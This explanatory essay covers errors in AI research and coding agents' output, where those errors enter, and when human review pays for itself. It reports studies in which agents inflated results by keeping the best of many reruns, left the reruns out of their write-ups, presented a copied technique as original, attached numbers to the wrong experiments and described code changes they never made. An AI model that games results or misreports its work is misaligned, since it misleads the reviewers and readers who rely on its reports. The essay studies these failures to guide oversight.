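In their fourth test, Luo and colleagues checked whether the agents choose between experiments on validation scores, as they should, or on test scores. From each of 20 projects they took five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. A system that ignores test scores would choose the same candidate both times.

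| Candidate chosen, in 200 trials | Original scores | Test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist: best on training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist: worst on training and validation | 0% | 49.0% |
| Agent Laboratory: best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |

Real projects rarely produce scores that contradict each other this sharply, so the test shows that the bias exists but not how much it inflates a typical result. The bias arises because both systems give test scores to the component that picks the winner. This fault is in the pipeline's software before any run starts, so a reviewer who checks what that component can access may fix the problem for every future run. Luo and colleagues also found that an automated auditor detected such pitfalls far better with logs and code than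 with the paper alone.

Newer agents produce the same kind of error even without such a software fault. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training technique that beats a strong baseline. Epoch compared the results with a recent human-designed technique that the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch accounted for how much the method slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

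Both agents nevertheless reported inflated results. When they stopped making progress, they reran nearly identical training runs and kept the ones that scored well, much as Anthropic's agents had done with random starting points. If repeated runs of one method vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of ten will score about 1.5 points above the method's true average. In the X-ray experiment, that could account for most of A's two-point lead over B.

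The transcripts show that both models recognized what they were doing. Fable 5 called its reruns "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the metrics. Sol's write-up didn't mention them. Both models also presented their methods as more original than they were. GPT-6 Astra, a later model that had probably seen the human technique in training, based its method on a partial copy of that technique without saying so.

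Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. A reviewer who checked every reported number against the training runs would have found a run for each one and passed the paper. The write-ups mislead the reader because they leave out information about the other runs, which is in the logs.

Kirgis and colleagues went through their agents' model calls and code and found no significant reward hacking. Some helper agents invented or misreported results, five times in all, but the main agent had instructions to double-check their work and caught each case before the draft. Unlike the agents in Epoch's test, these agents had a question to answer and no benchmark score to raise. Arcadia Impact's experience with its own runs is consistent with this, but the evidence comes from only a handful of tasks. A team short of time could reasonably start by looking for selection errors in runs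 that optimize a score. It should expect this to take a while, since Kirgis's team spent over a hundred hours on the logs, according to its short account of the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

### Numbers and claims in the write-up

The largest recent count of errors comes from *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. An AI judge checked each submission against its code and logs, and 114 of the 135 failed this integrity check. Most often, the submission claimed work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. GPT-6-Astra passed on 11 of the 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, while the other six agents never passed.

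The failure rate needs careful interpretation because a single failed item was enough to fail a submission, and because the result depends on the judge. In *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), a second AI judge regraded 30 of the submissions and passed twice as many as the first. The agents' task specification already stated everything the judge would check, including the rule that every number must trace to the logs, so rewriting it would probably not have prevented many of these failures.

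Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked for outright cheating, such as typed-in results or test answers leaking into training, and found almost none. The submissions failed because the papers did not match the work. The researchers labeled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the agent's files, but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. One paper reported 0.1000 as an encoder's result. That value appears 24 times in the agent's files, but the closest match is a configuration setting.

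This is a change from early 2025, at least in emphasis. Beel and colleagues' evaluation of The AI Scientist, summarized in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), found wrong or invented numbers in four of seven manuscripts. A misplaced number is harder to catch than an invented one because it passes a simple search of the output files. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' data, 87% to 95% of the misplaced numbers passed that search. A registry of all values, like the one AutoResearchClaw keeps, could have the same weakness unless it also checks which experiment each value came from.

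Meng and colleagues traced some of these mismatches to how work passes between stages. When they reran the final solutions from The AI Scientist, the scores reported in 7 of 12 papers didn't match the results. In four of those seven, the model writing the paper received summaries from every stage and reported the score of an ablation instead of the submitted solution. One paper reported 25.39 for a solution that scored 22.79. In AutoResearchClaw, the writing agent wasn't given the logic of the final code and had to describe the method from notes about the experiments. The description matched the code in only 3 of 15 papers.

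Meng and colleagues built ScientistOne, the system that ranked best in this audit, and had to adapt the other systems to tasks they weren't designed for, so the ranking may favor their own work. The causes they found are more useful than the ranking. They also report that one ScientistOne paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, although the code was an ordinary routing heuristic that never called a language model.

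Invented references also enter at this stage. DeepScientist wrote its bibliography from the model's memory, and 42 of its 201 references didn't exist. The AI Scientist and ScientistOne retrieved their references from a database, and none were invented. A program can look up most references, so a person doesn't need to check those.

Interpretation is harder to check by machine. In *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), scientists judged 102 statements from three reports by Kosmos, an agent that analyzes datasets and reads the literature. They confirmed 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis and 82.1% of those based on the literature, but only 57.9% of those that combined the two into an interpretation. These percentages imply only 19 interpretive statements, 11 of them accurate, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. The developers also chose the three reports. Still,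 the large gap suggests that a reviewer with an hour for such a report should start with the sentences that interpret the findings.

### Errors in agent-written code

There are several counts of errors in agent-written code, but each covers a different part of the path from issue to merge.

Misleading results can start with the task specification. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or discarded flawed tasks in a coding benchmark. In 141 tasks, the tests depended on something the instructions never mentioned. In 22, the instructions gave away the solution. In 34, the tests left part of the required change unchecked. One of those 34 required a new cache, but its tests covered only the error cases, so a cache that stored nothing would pass.

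Weak tests are harder to notice than hidden requirements because they let broken code pass, while a hidden requirement makes correct code fail visibly. People can run the tests against a stub that does nothing useful to find weak ones before an agent writes any code.

For the coding stage, *SAFEdit* (2026) sorts failed edits into four causes: the agent misread the instruction, got the logic wrong, broke something that used to work, or updated only part of the affected code (for example, renaming a function but not its calls). The classification covers only edits that failed their tests, so it misses the same mistakes in code whose tests were too weak to catch them.

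Misleading results can also enter at the end of the pipeline, in the description that comes with a pull request. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) classified cases in which the description didn't match the code. Of these mismatched descriptions, 45.4% claimed a change that the agent hadn't made, and 22.0% left out significant changes. The proportions varied by agent. Claims of missing changes made up 74.0% of the mismatches with GitHub Copilot, while understatements made up 52.8% with Cursor. As with the research results, the discrepancy arises at the last step, when the work is described, and a reviewer can see it by comparing the description with the work.

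### A census by origin and first visibility

These counts don't show that most errors enter in the write-up. Lee and colleagues had scientists set the research directions and make 112 edits to the specifications and grading rubrics, which left fewer errors to enter at the start. Meng and colleagues used tasks with fixed scoring programs. Both audits also checked papers against their records, which can miss an unfair test that was reported accurately. A team whose agents choose their own data and baselines should expect more errors to begin in the plan than these audits found, and it needs to count its own errors to find out how many.

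The table assumes that the system keeps complete logs. Without them, errors that are first visible in the logs may stay hidden. The last column gives the earliest review that could catch each error, though reviewers may not usually catch it then.

| Error | Origin | First visible | Earliest review that can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy or arbitrary benchmark | Plan | Plan, if it lists the rejected options | Specification-time |
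| Arbitrary choice of metric | Plan | Plan | Specification-time |
| Selection on test scores built into the pipeline | Pipeline software | Pipeline software, before any run | Specification-time |
| Shortcut in the data or metric that nobody foresaw | Specification | Logs, once an agent uses it | Mid-run |
| Undisclosed subsample or synthetic data | Run | Code and logs | Mid-run |
| Best of many near-identical reruns | Run | Logs | Mid-run |
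| Real number attached to the wrong experiment | Write-up | Draft beside the result files | Output-time |
| Method description that doesn't match the code | Write-up | Draft beside the code | Output-time |
| Invented reference | Write-up | Bibliography | Output-time |
| Conclusion that goes beyond the evidence | Analysis or write-up | Draft | Output-time |
| Coding: tests too weak to catch a broken change | Issue and tests | Tests, when someone tries a stub | Specification-time |
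| Coding: description claims a change that isn't there | Pull request description | Description beside the code | Output-time |

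## What an error costs and when a check pays for itself

A team can use a census like this to estimate how often each kind of error occurs. Whether a check is worth a reviewer's time also depends on how likely the reviewer is to catch the error and how much damage it would do if missed.

### The break-even rule

Let p be the chance that an error is present, c the catch rate, V the loss the team avoids by catching the error now, and r the cost of the check. The check catches an error with probability p × c and saves V each time it does, so on average it pays for itself when

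p × c × V > r

Suppose a two-hour specification review costs $300, one specification in five has a serious flaw, and the reviewer catches 60% of such flaws. The review finds a serious flaw 12% of the time (0.2 × 0.6), so it pays for itself if the flaw would cost more than $300 / 0.12 = $2,500. If the reviewer caught only 30% of the flaws, the break-even loss would be $5,000.

Reviewers can also introduce errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) accounts for this with a version of the rule that uses the share of items still wrong after review. In the example, that share is 8%. If reviewers also spoiled some sound specifications and raised the share to 12%, the break-even loss would increase to $3,750.

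Under the rule, a reviewer either does a check or skips it, but reviewers also decide how long to look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who finds errors quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair, and wastes 600 minutes if it gets through. Checking is then not worth the time if fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. If 1% do, the reviewer should spend just under a minute on each draft, and if 10% do, about 12 minutes.

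In this model, a better agent saves the reviewer time but doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through unless the agent's own error rate is below 0.85%. The reviewer stops when the remaining chance of an error has fallen to that level, however good the original draft was.

All of this depends on a good estimate of p. Lijo tested the effect of a bad estimate by giving an AI reviewer 40 financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. The reviewer let no wrong figures through when it was told the true error rate. When told that the rate was 3%, it skipped checking in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained an error. The reviewer was a language model with the costs written into its prompt, so people may behave differently, but anyone who underestimates p will skip checks worth doing.

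A team needs to audit many drafts to show that the error rate p is low enough to skip review. To be 95% confident that p is below a given threshold, the number of drafts it audits has to be roughly three divided by that threshold, and none of them can contain an error. For a threshold of 0.85%, that is about 352 drafts.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review of code is no longer worth its cost. AI reviewers catch more and more of the defects that people used to catch, while an hour of a person's time costs as much as before. Here p is the chance that an error remains after AI review. Even when p is small, a check can be justified if V is large. With p at 1%, c at 60% and an hour of review at $150, the break-even loss is $25,000. A bug in a payment system could easily cost that much, but a bug in a script that one person uses probably wouldn't.

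### What makes up the loss

V has four parts: wasted compute, rework, damage to later work that builds on the result, and harm to people who rely on it.

Wasted compute is the easiest loss to price. In *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026), an agent spent three days and $2,430 in model use rewriting 189 files of a large program. If a flawed specification had wasted the entire run, the compute loss would have been just under the $2,500 in the example. Anthropic's nine-agent experiment cost about $18,000, so the same two-hour review would have been worthwhile there on compute alone if it had been as likely to catch a fatal flaw as in the example.

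Rework means finding the cause of an error, fixing it and checking the result again. For small code changes, agents have made the fixing cheap. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) had three models repair defective pull requests with feedback from an automated checker, at an average cost of $0.17 to $1.73 per change, which is less than the cost of a few minutes of a person's time.

Errors can also damage later work. *FeatureArc* (2026) had coding agents build features in stages, each on top of the last. Agents succeeded at 70.2% of stages that followed a success but only 22.6% of those that followed a failure. Part of this gap probably exists because a feature that is hard at one stage is also hard at the next. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) warns of a similar problem in its own data, where the tasks built on the most unfixed defects came from runs that were already failing. *FeatureArc*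 also traced individual failures, which gives better evidence than the gap does. Defects from earlier stages fully explained 47.1% of the failed later stages and partly explained another 25.9%.

The harm to people who rely on a result is the hardest part to put a dollar figure on. If a hospital adopts method A because of a flawed comparison, the harm depends on how many scans A misreads and what happens to those patients. The break-even rule makes this easier because the team only has to judge whether the harm would be more or less than, say, $2,500.

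V grows with delay when other work or other people come to depend on the error. If each run costs $500, the review in the example isn't worth its price for a specification used for one run, but it is for one used for eight, where a flaw would waste $4,000 of compute. V also jumps when an agent takes an action nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a dataset or emailing people outside the organization. Publication is similar, since authors can correct a paper but can't reach everyone who read the first version.

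### Do errors cost more the later someone finds them?

Many software engineers believe that a defect takes far more work to fix the longer it goes unnoticed. The usual explanation is that any later work based on the mistake must also be fixed. *An Ounce of Prevention* (McConnell, 2001) argues that changing one sentence in the requirements can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of documentation. If the same were true of research agents, it would be a strong reason to spend review hours on the specification.

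The best-known numbers come from the software engineer Barry Boehm, who first reported the effect in 1976. His 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* plotted data from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs, showing that the cost of a fix rose about 100-fold before delivery. McConnell cites a later estimate by Boehm and Philip Papaccio that requirements defects cost 50 to 200 times as much to fix once they reach users.

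Boehm later qualified the claim. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote that fixing a problem after delivery is "often 100 times" more expensive, but put the ratio closer to 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems. They added that good architecture can greatly reduce the increase even in large systems by confining most fixes to small, separate modules.

The evidence behind the large ratios is thin. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) followed the citations and found that nearly all of them led back to Boehm's book or related work. The original data points aren't available to check. Another popular set of ratios, rising from 1 during design to between 60 and 100 after release, is usually attributed to an "IBM Systems Sciences Institute" study. In *Rubric*, Bossavit traced the ratios to course notes from 1981 and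 found that the institute was an internal training program. *Diseased disciplines* reports that the author behind another widely copied chart admitted to not recording repair times accurately and to using averages from other studies.

Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers logged the phase in which each defect entered, the phase in which they removed it and how long they worked on it. The table gives the results for errors in the requirements.

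| Where the team removed the requirements error | Median time to fix |
|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 minutes |
| Design inspection | 9 minutes |
| Code inspection | 13 minutes |
| Unit test (one component at a time) | 10 minutes |
| Integration test (components together) | 33 minutes |
| System test | 24 minutes |

The times within each phase varied so widely that none of these differences was statistically significant. The only significant increase for any type of defect was for planning errors, which took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 minutes in a unit test. This threefold increase is far below Boehm's factor of 100.

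The study has important limits. Every project used the Team Software Process, which relies on frequent early reviews and was developed by the employer of two of the authors. Those reviews may have removed the errors that would have taken the most work to fix later. The projects were also mostly small, with a median length of about two months, and the data stop at delivery, where the largest ratios in the older literature apply. Menzies and colleagues accept that the effect may sometimes occur and argue only that nobody should assume it always does.

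Other evidence suggests that the time needed to fix a defect increases modestly the later it is found. In *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, Jones plotted about 7,000 defects from a safety-critical project and found that fixing time grew roughly with the square root of the number of phases between the mistake and its discovery. On that curve, a defect that survives for four phases takes twice as long to fix as one that survives for one. Jones also points out that early detection can be difficult, because people may be unwilling to read a requirements document but happy to try running the software, and some mistakes only show up when the parts run together.

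A few errors may also cost far more than the average. Hillel Wayne (2021), in the newsletter Computer Things, reviewed the literature and found most of it poor, but tentatively concluded that some bugs cost much more than others and that these tend to be design problems. In one study Wayne cites, the bugs that took six days or more to fix included unexpected interactions between features and poor performance across a whole system. Such problems are easier to catch in a design than in finished code. Wayne describes inferences of this kind as 30% research and 70% opinion.

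I would not justify a specification review with a factor of 100 or any other fixed multiplier. A team can estimate V from its own runs instead. These studies also measure only the time to fix a defect, which is the rework part of V. An error that takes ten minutes to fix at any stage can still do great damage if it goes uncorrected for a year.

### What remains when an agent can redo the work

*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* applies an old argument to agents: fixing a defect in the specification means editing a paragraph, while fixing the same defect in finished code means making a set of connected changes. But its own project shows that later fixes can be inexpensive. Redoing the entire rewrite would have cost about another $2,430, equal to about 16 hours of a reviewer's time at $150 an hour. When the team revised one interface decision after release, they changed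 a single source file and its tests.

If an agent can redo a day's work in an hour, fixing an error takes less compute and labor, but someone still has to check the new result. If a paper takes three hours to review properly, at $150 an hour, each rerun adds $450 of review, which may be more than the agent costs. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about AI in regulated firms, argues that whether a tool pays for itself depends on how expensive checking is compared with producing. When checking is much cheaper, as in copying fields from documents, the tool pays for itself even if people review everything. When checking takes nearly as much effort as making the judgment, it doesn't. Much of research review is closer to the second case.

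Reruns also help only after someone notices the error. If nobody notices that B had no tuning, the team won't rerun the experiment, and all the harm falls on readers. An agent that reruns an experiment many times can keep the luckiest result, as Epoch AI's agents did, so reruns can add errors as well as remove them.

Reruns that take few resources therefore weaken the case for early review mainly where a late reviewer can see the error and send the work back. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tested automated checks of the numbers in a pipeline of several agents, where the end check could flag errors but not send work back. Checking after every handoff left 68.6% of reports free of hallucinations (invented content), compared with 20.0% when the same check ran only at the end and 18.6% with no check. The paper concludes that timing matters more than method, but the earlier checks also passed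 corrections to the next agent. A late check followed by a rerun might have done much better than the end check alone.

### Where to inspect on a production line

Factories have a similar problem in deciding what to inspect, and operations research, the mathematical study of how to run organizations efficiently, has a long literature on it. The simplest result is the all-or-none rule of the quality-control statistician W. Edwards Deming. Under certain conditions, the cheapest policy is to inspect either every item or none (summarized in SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material*, 2005).

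If every item has the same chance p of being defective and inspection always finds the defect, inspecting an item saves p × V − r on average. This amount has the same sign for every item, so the best choice is to inspect all of them or none. The choice switches at p = r / V, which is the break-even rule with a perfect catch rate. Sampling becomes useful when p is unknown or keeps changing, because a sample shows whether a batch's p is above or below that threshold.

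Lijo's AI reviewer behaved almost exactly this way. A full check took nine lookups at a notional three minutes each, and an escaped error meant 600 lost minutes, so the break-even error rate was 27 / 600, or 4.5%. The model checked everything or nothing in 96% of reviews, and it switched from nothing to everything between error rates of 2% and 5%. But all-or-none is the wrong policy when the first few minutes of a check catch the most errors. Here, a single lookup caught about a third of the errors in a ninth of the time. At an error rate of 2%, one lookup would have taken slightly less time overall than checking everything or nothing, counting the time lost to escaped errors.

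When a production line has several stages, planners must also decide where to inspect. White (1969), in *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort*, models this choice as a shortest-route problem. Each stage is a possible inspection stop, the distance between two stops is the expected cost of letting items pass between them uninspected, and the shortest route is the cheapest inspection plan.

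*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) uses similar mathematics to decide when an AI agent should pause for its user. For each possible next check, the model adds the time to confirm the work so far to the expected time to find and correct any error and redo the steps after it. It works backwards from the final step to find the schedule with the lowest expected total time. In one example, an agent has five steps with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and every action takes one unit of time. After approving the first step, the user should check again after the second and third, then let the last two run together.

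Zhou and colleagues tested such schedules on 48 people supervising simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. The scheduled checks cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, compared with a single check at the end. They reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, and increased it by 4.5% when it came late. However, participants spent 78% of the task time waiting for the agent. A researcher who leaves an agent running overnight doesn't spend that time watching it, so the saving in reviewer hours could be quite different.

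A common rule on production lines is to inspect just before an expensive or irreversible step, such as sealing a part inside an engine, because V jumps there. In a research pipeline, the equivalent points come before a large training run, before an agent deletes data or contacts outsiders, and before publication. Zhou and colleagues suggest making checks mandatory before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

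### Where research differs from a factory

The simplest models assume inspection is reliable, but later ones allow for mistakes. *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy* allows for inspectors whose error rates are constant or vary at random, and *Location and sequencing of imperfect inspection operations in serial multi-stage production systems* (1991) adds mistakes made during repairs. But while a factory can measure its inspectors' error rates by giving them thousands of similar parts, a research team rarely knows what share of errors its reviewers catch, and that share falls as they have more to read.

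Zhou and colleagues assume that once a user approves a step, everything before it is correct. But in their preliminary study, people missed an error in 5 of 40 trials, on ordinary tasks such as booking a hotel. A wrong approval does more harm than a skipped check if later reviewers treat the approved part as settled. Their model also requires each output to be clearly right or wrong, which an overstated claim in a paper often isn't.

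White's model assumes that defects arise at known rates and independently at each stage. The independence assumption is the more serious problem. Two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors together catch 84% if their misses are independent, but only 60% if they miss the same errors. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) says that its results don't automatically carry over to correlated failures, such as those of agents that run on the same model.

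*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) gives formulas for how often a vote among agents is wrong when they can share a failure. Each of nine agents might normally be wrong 20% of the time, but 90% of the time in the one case out of ten where a shared failure occurs. A five-to-four vote is then wrong about 21% of the time, and a unanimous vote about 24% of the time. A reviewer who checked only close votes would miss the unanimous ones, which are more likely to be wrong.

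Checking the unanimous votes helps only if the checker doesn't share the failure. A checker who is wrong 2% of the time in every case cuts the error rate on those votes from 24% to 2%. One who is also wrong in every shared failure raises it slightly, to 26%. In research, a flawed specification can cause a shared failure, because every run inherits the flaw, and so does any reviewer who judges the results against that specification. A second review is therefore worth most when it relies on something the first one didn't, such as a dataset that the agents never saw or a reviewer who didn't write the specification.

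## How much reviewers catch as the load grows

A reviewer who catches 60% of errors in a quiet week may catch far fewer in a busy one, which makes fewer checks worth doing. At least four separate effects can cause this drop, though people tend to blame fatigue. Reviewers may have less time for each item, and their attention may slip during a long session. They also miss more errors when errors are rare, and they may trust a machine's output because it reads well. These problems need different remedies. A break doesn't help a reviewer who has two minutes for each paper, and extra time doesn't help much if the reviewer has already accepted the agent's conclusion.

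The best experiments on these effects come from radiology and psychology laboratories, where researchers know how many errors or targets there were to find. Researchers almost never know that in field studies of code review, so those studies show how reviewers' behavior changes but not how their catch rate does.

### Less time for each item

To find an error, a reviewer usually has to compare two things, such as a claim with a table, or the table with the code that produced it. A reviewer with half the time makes fewer comparisons and will probably skip the slow ones first, such as checking a table against the logs.

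In a 2015 pilot study, *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors*, Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues had five radiologists read abdominal CT scans at their normal pace and at about twice that pace. The rate of major misses rose from 10% to 26.6% at the faster pace. With only five readers, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the design is good because the researchers set the pace. People who choose their own pace may read quickly because the material is easy.

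In most studies of code review, nobody knows how many defects the code contained. SmartBear, which sells code review software, published a well-known study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco in 2006 and advised reading no more than about 400 lines at a time. The study measured defects found per line of code, so when a fast review found few defects, the reviewer could have been careless or the code could have been clean.

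Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk had better data for their 2009 paper, *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*. They analyzed two sets of programs, 371 and 246, from a training course in which developers recorded their defects at every stage, so they could estimate the share that a review removed. Reviews at 200 lines an hour or slower, or at least 18 minutes for a 60-line change, found more than half of the defects in the code. Speed still mattered after the researchers accounted for the developers' ability. However, the developers were reviewing their own programs, and someone new to the code might need to go slower.

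### Attention during a long session

Attention can also decline when the time per item stays the same. In the classic experiment, reported in Norman Mackworth's 1948 paper *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, participants watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small regular steps and had to respond when it occasionally made a double step. The test lasted two hours, with 12 double steps in each half hour. Participants missed about 16% of them in the first half hour, 26% in the second, and 28% by the end. Most of the decline came within the first hour, so a reviewer can't assume that an hour-long session is short enough to avoid this decline.

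Experts doing real work may not show this pattern. In *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer* (2024), Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analyzed how 360 readers examined the mammograms of more than a million women. As a session went on, the readers worked faster and raised fewer false alarms, and the share of cancers they found didn't change significantly. Unlike Mackworth's participants, who mostly waited, the readers had to actively judge each image.

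A full day of work may affect accuracy differently from a single session. In 2010, Elizabeth Krupinski and colleagues tested 40 radiologists on bone X-rays before and after a day of clinical reading. Their accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The decline was real but small compared with the effect of doubling the reading speed.

Reading a paper or a code change is more like reading mammograms than watching Mackworth's clock. The clock task more closely resembles watching a dashboard while an agent runs for six hours, with nothing to do until something looks wrong. So I worry about declining attention mostly in mid-run review.

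### Misses increase when errors are rare

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed how rarity affects detection. Participants looked for tools among other objects in images that resembled airport baggage scans, and the researchers varied how many of the images contained a tool. The first two columns below give their results, and the other two are calculated from those.

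| Images with a target | Targets missed | Found per 1,000 images | Missed per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 465 | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 84 | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 7 | 3 |

People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner. They also require stronger evidence before they report a target, which reduces false alarms but increases misses. Some misses are motor errors made after a long series of "no" answers. In a 2007 experiment by Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff, the increase in misses largely disappeared when participants could correct their last response. Their displays were simple, though, and the increase has been harder to eliminate in more difficult searches.

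Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 cancer cases and 50 normal ones into the ordinary workload of a breast screening practice, where well under 1% of cases are cancers. Radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When they read the same 100 cases in a single batch, they missed 12%.

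If reviewers of agents' work behave in the same way, review will get harder as agents improve. Better agents would still be worth having, since missed errors in the table fall from 35 to 3 per 1,000 items. But misses fall only about 12-fold while the error rate falls 50-fold, because reviewers become less reliable. Reviewers also find only 7 errors per 1,000 items, down from 465, so the same reading time prevents far fewer misleading results.

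Errors are still common in agents' research papers, as the high failure rate in Lee and colleagues' integrity check shows, but a serious kind of error can be rare even when minor ones are not. A reviewer who finds a mislabeled number in most papers may see only one fabricated dataset in a year, and may have stopped checking for fabrication by then.

Participants in these experiments made quick visual decisions, and none spent an hour on a single item. A written checklist might protect paper reviewers from part of the effect, because following it would mean opening the result files whether or not they expected to find a problem.

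### Trust in machine output

The fourth effect can occur even when the reviewer is fresh and has plenty of time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on how people oversee automated systems. People often accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. They agree more readily if they see the suggestion before forming their own view. They also rely on cues that have little to do with accuracy, such as fluent style or citations. Experienced developers who supervise coding agents may assume that an agent will follow its stated plan, or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

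Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured automation bias with a simulated flying task in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, published in 1999. Some participants had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had only the gauges. When the aid failed to announce events that the gauges showed, participants with the aid missed 41% of them, compared with 3% for participants without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, participants followed it about 65% of the time.

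Experienced reviewers handle wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones, but they still err often. In the 2023 study *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. The study had no group without suggestions, so these gaps combine the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice.

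In a 2025 trial described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 physicians in Pakistan to diagnose, all of whom had taken a course in using AI. One group saw correct advice from a language model on every case, and the other saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The physicians were free to ignore the advice, but the first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%. The training had not made them immune to bad advice, although the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

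In review of agents' research, the nearest equivalent is the agent's summary. A reviewer who first reads "A beats B by two points" is likely to read the tables as support for that claim. Starting with the result files takes little extra time and should reduce anchoring, because the reviewer has to decide what they show before seeing the agent's answer. None of these trials tested that reading order, however.

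Users can also trust a coding agent instead of inspecting its permission prompts, in which it may ask for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. In *Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 engineering post, Anthropic reported that users of its coding tool approve 93% of these prompts. The company calls the problem approval fatigue, a term Mitchell and colleagues also use for users who stop paying close attention to what they approve.

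The 93% approval rate doesn't measure how many harmful requests reviewers catch. If 7% of all requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 93%, but so would someone who refused 7% at random. To tell them apart, you would have to check how many approved requests were harmful and how many refused ones were harmless.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, from February 2026, suggests that experienced users still supervise the agent even though they approve fewer of its steps. New users let the agent proceed without any approval prompts in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. They may have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. It is unknown whether they catch more this way, because they also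 give the agent different work.

Mitchell and colleagues also worry that people will gradually lose the skill to review because the machine does so much of the work. Their paper argues a position and has no experiment, but a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues gives some support. Before four Polish centers introduced an AI detection tool, their doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies done without the tool. The patients and workload may also have changed, so the tool may not explain the whole drop.

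### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happens to code review as the load grows. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. The researchers, who worked independently of the company, followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

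Output per developer roughly doubled. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The median size of a change also rose, from 35 to 61 lines. A reviewer reading at the same pace would have needed roughly three and a half times as many hours.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
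|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only a silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |

Because the total volume tripled, these shares don't show how the counts changed. Pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, and those that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. It looks as though each reviewer had a fairly fixed capacity for careful reviews, and the additional work got a silent approval or no human review.

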